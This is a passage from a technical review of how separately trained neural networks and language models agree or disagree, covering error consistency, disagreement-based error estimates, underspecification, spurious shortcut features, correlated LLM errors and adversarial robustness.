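Error consistency is 0 if the networks' errors overlap as much as chance predicts and 1 if they fall on the same inputs. If two networks are each 90 percent accurate and their errors are independent, both are expected to be right on 81 percent of inputs and both wrong on 1 percent, so their expected agreement is 0.82. If they agree on 94 percent of inputs, their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Out of 100 photographs, each network then gets ten wrong, and seven of those are the same for both, compared with about one if their errors were independent.

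Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a network gives. The two networks' disagreement rate is 6 percent if they always choose the same wrong label for those seven photographs and 13 percent if they always choose different wrong labels, but their error consistency is 0.67 in both cases.

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, using line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the classifiers' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. The highest consistency for line drawings, 0.793, was between two networks of different design, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. On the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, consistency averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50.

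Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. Two sorting programs can use different methods and still produce the same list. Error consistency's correction for chance assumes that every picture is equally difficult. If some are blurred or mislabeled, most classifiers will fail on them, and error consistency will be high even between networks with little else in common.

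### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the rate at which two networks disagree is often close to their test error. Nakkiran and Bansal had already reported this for networks trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues found that it also roughly holds for networks trained on the same data. The table gives their results, averaged over 100 networks, for the image classifier ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

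| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training photographs only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the photographs only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The table also shows how often networks' answers differ when they are trained on the same photographs. Zhang and colleagues lacked this control when they compared the decision patterns of networks trained on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet. Two networks with no training photographs in common disagreed on about 35 percent of the test photographs. Two networks trained on the same photographs in the same order, with only their starting weights different, still disagreed on 31 percent. Most of the disagreement therefore does not require different training examples. This does not rule out memorisation, because two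 runs may memorise different details of the same photographs.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and error to calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, on average, so answers given a probability of 90 percent are right nine times out of ten. Here the classifier is the whole collection of possible runs, and its probability for "cat" is the share of runs that answer "cat".

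Suppose the only labels are "cat" and "dog", and 90 percent of runs label each of 100 photographs "cat". If the collection of runs is calibrated, 90 of the photographs show cats and ten show dogs.

- Two randomly chosen runs disagree if one answers "cat" and the other "dog". The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.
- A single run misclassifies 10 percent of the 90 cats, which is nine photographs, and 90 percent of the ten dogs, which is another nine. Its error rate is 18 percent.

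For any other share q, disagreement and error are both 2q(1 − q). They are therefore also equal when averaged over all the photographs, and Jiang and colleagues prove the same for more than two labels.

The equality holds on average but not for individual photographs. In the example, a run has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about a cat and a 90 percent chance of being wrong about a dog. Two runs have the same 18 percent chance of disagreeing on either, so disagreement does not show which photographs are the dogs.

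The equality can also hold when none of the unshared features is overfitted and the networks disagree because each has learned only some of the valid features. In the car example, suppose each run is equally likely to learn headlights or wheels, and photographs of cats also have two views in the same proportions. Half the runs then misclassify each single-view photograph, so the average error is 10 percent. Two runs learn different views half the time, so the average disagreement is also 10 percent.

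### Where calibration fails

If the collection of runs is not calibrated, error and disagreement can be far apart. The runs below always give "cat" a share of 90 percent, but the proportion of real cats varies:

| Photographs that are really cats | Average error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 18% | 18% |
| 70% | 34% | 18% |

Jiang and colleagues proved that the average difference between error and disagreement is at most a measure of the collection's calibration error. This limit is loose. For networks that differed only in their starting weights, the calibration error was about 0.10, but the difference was 0.03. The proof does not explain why one pair of runs usually gives a good estimate, because it concerns the average over all pairs.

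Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. Disagreement reliably estimates error if the runs are calibrated on the new data, but checking calibration requires labels for those data, and anyone with those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

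Calibration can also change from one set of photographs to another. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10's test photographs and on CINIC-10, which has the same categories but includes photographs from an additional source. On both sets, calibration was worse for photographs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. The relationship seems real, but calibration explains it less well than the proof suggests.

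Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one kind of picture and tested them on another, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. For networks first trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in most combinations of training and test pictures. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

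### Inconsistency, instability and the generalization gap

The disagreement rate ignores how confident the networks are. With two labels, probabilities of 51 and 49 percent for "cat" count as a disagreement, while 51 and 99 percent count as agreement. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, compare the probabilities themselves, and define two quantities:

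- Inconsistency is the average difference between the predictions of two runs on the same training data.
- Instability is how much the average prediction over many runs changes when a new sample from the same source replaces the training data.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the differences between probabilities. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart, so both quantities can be estimated without labels.

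Johnson and Zhang proved a limit on the generalization gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss. If D is the sum of inconsistency and instability, the simpler version of their result is that the average gap is at most

2γ√(D × I / n),

where n is the number of training examples, γ measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the predictions, and I measures how much the final weights depend on the particular training examples. (This version requires I to be small enough compared with nγ²D.) In words, the gap must be small if runs make similar predictions, the weights depend little on the particular examples, and there are many examples. Cutting D to a quarter halves the limit if nothing else changes.

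Inconsistency usually doesn't change by itself. Making training more random tends to raise it, but also tends to make the weights depend less on the examples, which lowers I. Measuring I is hard for a large network, so the formula alone does not establish that less consistent networks have larger gaps.

Johnson and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each dataset, they trained eight networks on each of four separate sets of 4,000 photographs, and repeated this for many training procedures. Procedures with a higher D generally had a larger gap, provided the weights had settled by the end of training. The researchers ensured this by gradually shrinking the weight updates or by averaging the weights over many updates. Without either step, large updates raised inconsistency even when the gap stayed the same. When the weights had settled, inconsistency alone predicted the gap almost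 as well as D.

They then compared inconsistency with sharpness, a common predictor of the gap that measures how steeply the training loss rises around the final weights. In ten combinations of network and dataset, including two with text, they predicted each network's gap from the other networks in the same group. The prediction error ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 for inconsistency and from 0.21 to 1.00 for two measures of sharpness, on a scale where values near 1 mean very poor predictions. Inconsistency did better than both measures in all ten groups, though each group had only 16 to 20 networks.

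The simple equality of disagreement and error held closely on only one of the three datasets that Johnson and Zhang used to test it. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they included many networks that still made errors on their training examples.

Johnson and Zhang reduced inconsistency on purpose by training two networks at the same time and penalising differences between their predictions. This lowered the error of a food classifier from 6.00 to 5.77 percent. The improvement fits the claim by Chen and colleagues that what networks do not share is often overfitted. But each network also learns from the other's predictions, as in knowledge distillation, and may pick up valid features it would otherwise have missed, which could also explain the lower error.

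### Equal test scores, different behaviour on changed data

Ordinary test examples come from the same source as the training data, so they may not reveal differences between networks that matter on other data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On the standard test, they all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

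McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentence pairs for which a shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with the subject and object swapped like this, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would score 50. The standard test had not revealed this variation.

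*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about the same 100 networks. Those that handled such sentences relatively well and those that relied on the shortcut were in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights, so the two groups had reached different kinds of solution.

Some failures barely varied between networks. McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the networks wrongly inferred "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers". No network answered more than 4 percent of these examples correctly, and the average was about 1 percent. On average, two networks therefore disagreed on at most about 2 percent of the examples, although both were almost always wrong.

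Disagreement was a poor estimate of error even on the standard test. Two networks disagreed on an average of 6.9 percent of the examples, less than half their error rate of about 16 percent. A typical pair therefore gave the same wrong answer to at least 9 percent of the examples. All 100 networks were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 examples, about a third of an average network's errors. McCoy and colleagues found that some of these examples arguably had wrong labels, while others seemed to mislead the networks because their two sentences had many words in common.

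### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem the general name "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many networks that do equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. These networks may behave differently on data from other sources, and which one training produces depends on details such as the random seed.

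D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger image classifier, from the same pretrained weights. They tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Network | Test photographs | Error | Disagreement rate |
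|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% |

Disagreement rose with error but was always much lower, at about two-thirds of the error for ResNet-50 and about half for BiT. The copies of BiT may have shared more mistakes because they had the same pretrained weights, which would also fit the BERT results. However, Jiang and colleagues found that pretraining often brought disagreement closer to error on changed pictures, so this explanation is uncertain.

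Accuracy varied much more on some altered photographs than on the originals. The standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy across seeds was 0.1 points on ImageNet and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. A network's ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical networks. Two classifiers of eye photographs that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had almost the same calibration for the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration for a fifth type.

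They distinguish such failures from those caused by a misleading pattern that training rewards. In one case they cite, a skin lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Most runs should learn this pattern, as with the grass in photographs of cows, so comparing them could easily miss the failure.

Two networks can score differently on a small test set by chance, without any real difference between them. To separate chance from real variation, Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The standard deviation of test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. After allowing for chance in the test set, Jordan estimated the real variation at 0.21 and 2.08 points. Most of the apparent variation between the BERT-base networks therefore came from the test examples.

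### Agreement as a predictor of accuracy on changed data

Disagreement between networks can help predict their error even when the two are not equal. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested collections of networks on both original and changed data. They plotted each network's accuracy on the changed data against its accuracy on the original data, after converting percentages to the probit scale, which stretches out values near 0 and 100 percent. For many kinds of change, the points fell close to a straight line. When this happened, the agreement rates of pairs of networks, plotted in the same way, also formed a line with nearly the same slope and intercept.

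Researchers can find the agreement line without labels for the changed data, so they can use it in place of the accuracy line. For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 90 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs has a probit value of 1.28. The agreement line converts this to 0.876, which corresponds to 81 percent accuracy on the foggy photographs. The accuracy line gives 80 percent.

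If agreement does not follow a clear line, the method's predictions may be unreliable. On tissue images from different hospitals and photographs from wildlife cameras in different places, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a clear line. Where the lines were clear, the predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points or less. The match between the two lines has been observed but not proved, and on the foggy photographs it held for neural networks but not for other classifiers such as random forests.

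Fine-tuned networks are a harder case because they start from the same pretrained weights and may end up too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this for image and language networks. Of the sources of randomness it compared, only random starting weights for the final layer reliably produced matching lines. Networks pretrained on different datasets and fine-tuned for the same task could also produce them. Whether agreement is informative can therefore depend on which networks the researcher chooses.

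Another approach searches for a classifier that disagrees with the original network as much as possible on the changed data while agreeing with it on the original data. It then uses the amount of disagreement to calculate an upper limit on the network's error. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that if the search finds too little disagreement, the limit looks more precise but may be lower than the true error.

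### Seeds in newer language models

BERT and ResNet-50 are small by current standards, and repeating such experiments on large language models is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that this expense makes comparisons across several seeds rare. The paper uses three seeds to study biases in fine-tuned models.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each language model on each dataset and scored how often they complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised the score in every case, but the amount depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, copies of a Llama model with about a billion weights scored between 0.73 and 0.82. Testing one copy would have shown that the score rose, but given an unreliable estimate of how much.

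Because these scores are averages, two copies with the same score may comply with different requests. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also measures how often copies trained with different seeds give the same answer to an input, and how often they give the same correct answer. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the share of inputs on which both copies make the same mistake. Unlike the disagreement rate, this calculation requires correct labels.

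### Mistakes that every run makes

Without assuming calibration, disagreement gives only a minimum for the error. When two networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error is at least half their disagreement rate. For ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, this minimum was about 25 percent, while the actual error was 74 percent. For BERT on the passive sentences, the minimum was at most 1 percent, while the actual error was about 99 percent.

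The difference between the average error and the disagreement rate consists largely of mistakes the networks share. Suppose that there are two labels, that every network misclassifies the same 8 percent of photographs, and that on another 4 percent each network is equally likely to be right or wrong. The average error is 8 + 2 = 10 percent, but the disagreement rate is only 2 percent, which here exactly equals the part of the error that varies from network to network. Training more networks would not reveal the other 8 percent, but comparing their answers with correct labels would.

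The rate at which two networks disagree does not identify the feature or decision pattern responsible. They may disagree about a car because one lacks a wheel detector or because one has memorised an accidental detail, and the disagreement adds the same amount to the rate either way. To find the cause, researchers would have to change the suspected component and check whether the disagreement disappears.

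## Whether shared components deserve more trust

If several networks can make the same mistake, they can also learn the same bad feature or decision pattern. Chen and colleagues believe that shared patterns are more faithful to what a network has learned, and Liang and colleagues expected shared features to be reliable. Whether shared components are more trustworthy depends on what "trustworthy" means and why the networks share them.

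### Four meanings of "trustworthy"

Suppose an image classifier has a feature that responds to water and treats it as a sign of an otter. This feature could be trustworthy in four different senses:

| Meaning | What would have to be true of the water detector |
|---|---|
| Reproducible | Other training runs also produce it |
| Important to the output | Removing it changes the network's answers |
| Valid on new data | It still helps to identify otters in new photographs |
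| Right for the right reason | It responds to the otter, and not to something that often appears near otters |

The detector could easily be reproducible, important and valid on new photographs while responding to the water instead of the otter, as long as most of those photographs also show otters in water.

Finding the same detector in other networks is direct evidence only that it is reproducible. Evidence on whether shared components are more important is mixed. Removing universal neurons from GPT-2 and masking stable autoencoder features did disproportionate damage. In vision models, however, how widely a dimension recurred was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to the model's similarity structure.

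Finding a feature in many networks cannot establish that it is a sound basis for a prediction, because that also depends on the label. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, describe a feature that responds to flowers. Flowers are a good reason to label a photograph "daisy" but a bad reason to label it "monarch butterfly", and the number of networks that have the feature is the same for both labels.

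*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, reports calls for the field to make reproducible and falsifiable claims. The claim that a shared component is trustworthy is hard to falsify unless it specifies one of these meanings of "trustworthy".

### The common-cause problem

The case for trusting shared components is that an accident of one training run is unlikely to happen again in another. If a network memorises a smudge in one photograph because of its starting weights, a network with different starting weights will probably not do the same. A pattern that appears in both networks therefore probably has a cause outside either run.

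That cause may be a real property of otters or a misleading regularity in the training photographs. Two runs on the same data are both exposed to any such regularity, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

For example, suppose a network has 1,000 patterns, of which 500 are valid, 300 are accidents of its training run and 200 are shortcuts. In each further network trained on the same data, a valid pattern or a shortcut recurs with probability 0.8, and an accident with probability 0.1. The table gives the expected number of patterns that recur in every further network.

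| Further networks | Valid | Accidents | Shortcuts | Chance that a recurring pattern is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 400 | 30 | 160 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 320 | 3 | 128 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 164 | 0 | 66 | 0.71 |

The first recurrence is informative because it removes nine-tenths of the accidents, and almost none are left after the second. Valid patterns and shortcuts recur equally often, so their ratio stays at 5 to 2 and the chance that a recurring pattern is valid cannot exceed 5/7, or about 0.71. Requiring five recurrences instead of one raises that chance by only 0.03 and discards more than half of the valid patterns that passed the first test.

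In this example, the second network lacks 410 of the first network's patterns: 270 accidents, 100 valid patterns and 40 shortcuts. The claim by Chen and colleagues that unshared patterns are overfitted would be true of the 270 accidents, about two-thirds of the total.

However, if valid patterns recur less often than shortcuts, wide sharing can be evidence against a pattern's validity. This could happen if a category has several good clues and each network learns only some of them, while the shortcut is easy to learn. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) cites a theoretical argument that networks pick up misleading features because training favours simple ones. If valid patterns recur with probability 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, one recurrence raises the chance of validity to 0.57, but two lower it to 0.49 and five to 0.19.

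### Fragile features that many networks learn

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. A change designed to fool one network often fools others too, even if they have a different architecture and were trained on different examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that this happens because the networks have learned the same fragile features.

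Their definition uses two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and a feature f scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most harmful allowed small change to each input.

A faint texture can be useful without being robust. Suppose that f is 1 or −1 depending on the texture and matches the label, also 1 or −1, in 90 percent of photographs. The average of f times the label is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But if an invisible change to the photograph can always give f the wrong sign, the average under attack is −1.

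Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to classify real photographs:

1. They took a photograph from CIFAR-10, such as one of a dog, and chose a new class for it, such as "cat".
2. They changed the photograph slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. A person would still see a dog.
3. They labelled the changed photograph "cat", and did the same for the rest of the training set.
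4. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer categories.

| Training photographs | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, with a random new class for each photograph | 63.3% | 87.9% |
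| Changed, with the same new class for all photographs of one kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row gives the clearest evidence that the network used the fragile features. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The network reached 43.7 percent, while guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 percent, so it must have used the fragile features. The random version is slightly less clear, because a later analysis that the paper cites found that traces of the visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy.

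To connect these features to the spread of adversarial examples between networks, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on photographs they had changed to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from these photographs. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if networks share fragile features.

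Fragile features are therefore reproducible, affect the output, and remain predictive on new photographs from the same source. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that they do not come merely from overfitting noise in one training set. Whether a classifier that uses them is right for the right reason depends partly on what people want it to use. Ilyas and colleagues point out that for a classifier, a tail or an ear is no more natural a clue than any other equally predictive feature.

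Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute how useful fragile features are. They found that these features help little when networks learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of images or removing noise from them, while features that people can recognise remain useful. They therefore call fragile features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", or shortcuts specific to one way of training. If they are right, even a feature that recurs in many classifiers may do so because those classifiers share a training method.

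*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares 69 architectures by how well attacks on one network work on another. Changing the architecture affected this measure more than changing the starting weights or training settings. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed is therefore a poor way to detect shared fragile features.

### Shortcuts common to many image classifiers

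Wang and colleagues looked for shortcuts across all of ImageNet. They took the five most important features for each of its 1,000 classes from one network, and people judged whether each feature responded to the object itself or to something else. Of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, and they affected 357 classes. Examples include water for otters and human hands for rhinoceros beetles.

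The researchers then ranked the photographs in each of these classes by how strongly they activated its spurious features, and compared accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. All 89 models they tested did worse overall on photographs that lacked the usual cues. The classes with the largest accuracy gaps tended to be the same across models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data influence these biases far more than the training method does.

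A gap in accuracy does not prove that the missing cue is responsible, because otters on land might be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as an unusual posture. Neuhaus and colleagues ran a more direct test, using photographs that show only the cue. About 15 percent of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds clearly show a bird feeder, and another 15 percent show part of one. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of feeders with no hummingbird as "hummingbird", including some that showed bees on the feeder, even though "bee" was one of the available answers.

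Neuhaus and colleagues examined a single network and found 322 such features in 233 classes. Most of them also misled a wide range of other classifiers, which shows that a feature can be common to many classifiers and sufficient on its own to produce a wrong answer. Because the researchers searched for photographs that would expose the problem, the results do not measure how often it causes errors in ordinary use.

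Newer systems have similar problems. *SpurLens* (2025) tested language models that also accept images, and all of them recognised objects less accurately when the usual cues were absent, though the size of the drop varied with the model and the dataset.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Most of the evidence on large language models concerns shared answers rather than shared components. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

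| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models in the Hugging Face data and 97.5 percent of the pairs in the Helm data agreed on wrong answers more often than they would by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

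These baselines assume all the wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose one of them 70 percent of the time and each of the others 15 percent of the time. Two such models choosing independently would agree 53.5 percent of the time (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²). Much of the agreement may therefore come from the questions. Agreement of this kind is still a poor guide to the truth, because a tempting wrong option can lead many models to the same wrong answer.

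More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often. In the Helm data, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average ones. Being from the same company added only 2.2 points. Errors in the answer key might explain part of the accuracy effect. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent errors.

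Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. This tended to overrate models less accurate than the one supplying the answers, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake.

Several later studies also found shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority answer was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

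*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions made little difference, so errors in the key were not the main cause of the correlation. Unlike the study by Kim and colleagues, this one did not detect a difference between same-family pairs and other pairs in how closely their errors matched.

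*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. This is weaker evidence that the models learned the same false things than it appears, because the paper defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two models that answered "50 percent" to every question would have an error correlation of exactly 1, even if neither had learned anything false. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data, according to the paper.

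Shared errors quickly reduce the value of further agreement. If N forecasters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model. Ten copies are therefore worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.5. Copies of one model are an extreme case, but the formula sets a similar limit of 1/ρ for any group with a common source of error.

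### Networks that learn to withstand small changes

The fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues are a shared weakness, and adversarial training can reduce it. At each step, the training program changes every image, by at most a distance ε, in the way that most increases the network's error. It then trains the network to classify the changed images correctly, so the network can no longer rely on features that such a change would reverse. If adversarially trained networks also became more alike, that would be a reason to trust what they share.

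*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) found that they do. Similarity measures such as CKA can make two networks look alike when their features merely occur together, as with the headlight and wheel detectors, so the researchers first had to solve this problem.

One method is to make photographs that contain only the features a network uses. Jones (2022) explains it in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* with the example of a network that recognises cats by their tails. A program adjusts the pixels of a toucan photograph until the network's activations match those for a photograph of a cat. The toucan gains a cat's tail but not a cat's ears, because adding ears would not bring the activations any closer. A second network that recognises cats by their ears will not respond to the altered photograph as it does to a cat.

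The average CKA between nine architectures trained on ImageNet was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on the altered ones. But similarity rose with the networks' robustness to adversarial changes, even across architectures. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), which introduced a similar method at about the same time, also found high similarity between adversarially trained networks of different designs on CIFAR-10.

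The low similarity of ordinary networks is consistent with the evidence that they share fragile features, because an adversarial change can fool a second network even if the two share only a few of them.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. On altered photographs, similarity rose with robustness for all three datasets. On ordinary photographs, it rose consistently only for the full version of ImageNet; for CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only one of the four measures was significantly related to robustness. That measure compares which photographs lie closest together in each network's representation.

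On ordinary photographs, more robust networks agreed with one another less often. To find out why, Klabunde and colleagues removed the final layer from the most robust ImageNet networks and trained a new one on the existing representations. The new versions agreed with one another more often than the originals did, although they were less accurate. The earlier layers were therefore similar enough to support more consistent answers, and much of the disagreement had come from the final layer.

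Features that robust networks share are more trustworthy in that they are less likely to be fragile textures, but they may still be shortcuts. An imperceptible change to a photograph cannot remove a bird feeder, for example, so a robust network can still rely on the feeder to recognize birds. Wang and colleagues and Neuhaus and colleagues both found spurious features by examining adversarially trained networks.

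### Checks that add information

Training another network on the same data does little to distinguish valid patterns from shortcuts. Training one on data from a different source can help more if the shortcuts are less common there. In the worked example, 400 valid patterns, 30 accidents and 160 shortcuts recur in the second network. Suppose a third network is trained on data from a different source, where a shortcut recurs with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8. Then 320 valid patterns, 3 accidents and 32 shortcuts remain, and the chance that a remaining pattern is valid is 0.90. If the third network were trained on data from the original source, that chance would be 0.71.

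The held-out-half test does not provide this benefit, because both halves of the photographs come from one source. Even separate collections may be too similar, since photographs of otters from anywhere on the web are likely to show water. Mahner and colleagues compared seven models that had the same architecture and training task but were trained on different collections of captioned web images. The models' universality scores varied significantly less than those of seven randomly chosen models would. Switching from one web collection to another may therefore make little difference to what a network learns.

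Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that company and architecture labels are weak proxies for independence. The paper recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and checking whether that similarity predicts shared failures.

Tests on shifted data can expose a shortcut without a second network. To test the water detector, researchers could compare the classifier's accuracy on otters in water and otters on land, and count how often it labels an empty river "otter". The rankings by Wang and colleagues make such photographs easier to find in an existing collection. But someone has to suspect the right cue first. A test with otters on land would miss a shortcut based on the type of camera.

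Intervening on the component can show whether it causes the error. Neuhaus and colleagues developed one such intervention, called SpuFix. They split a class's score into a constant and a sum of contributions from separate components of the final hidden layer. SpuFix subtracts any positive contribution from a component that people have marked as spurious. Suppose a photograph of an empty feeder scores 6 for "hummingbird", with 5 coming from the feeder component, and the next-highest class scores 3. Subtracting the feeder's contribution lowers the "hummingbird" score to 1, so the network no longer chooses that class.

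SpuFix made classifiers rely less on the spurious features and barely changed their ordinary test accuracy. Wang and colleagues achieved a similar improvement by retraining only the final layer on photographs that lack the usual cues. Measuring these improvements required tests on unusual photographs. On ordinary photographs, a network can lose either a shortcut or a valid feature without losing accuracy if it has other clues to the same answer.

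Because classifiers share these features, Neuhaus and colleagues could also repair networks they had not examined by hand. For each spurious component in the original network, they found the direction in another network that varied most strongly with it across the training photographs of that class. They then removed that direction's positive contribution in the same way. This worked even for architectures very different from the original ResNet-50, so nobody had to mark the spurious features again for each new classifier.
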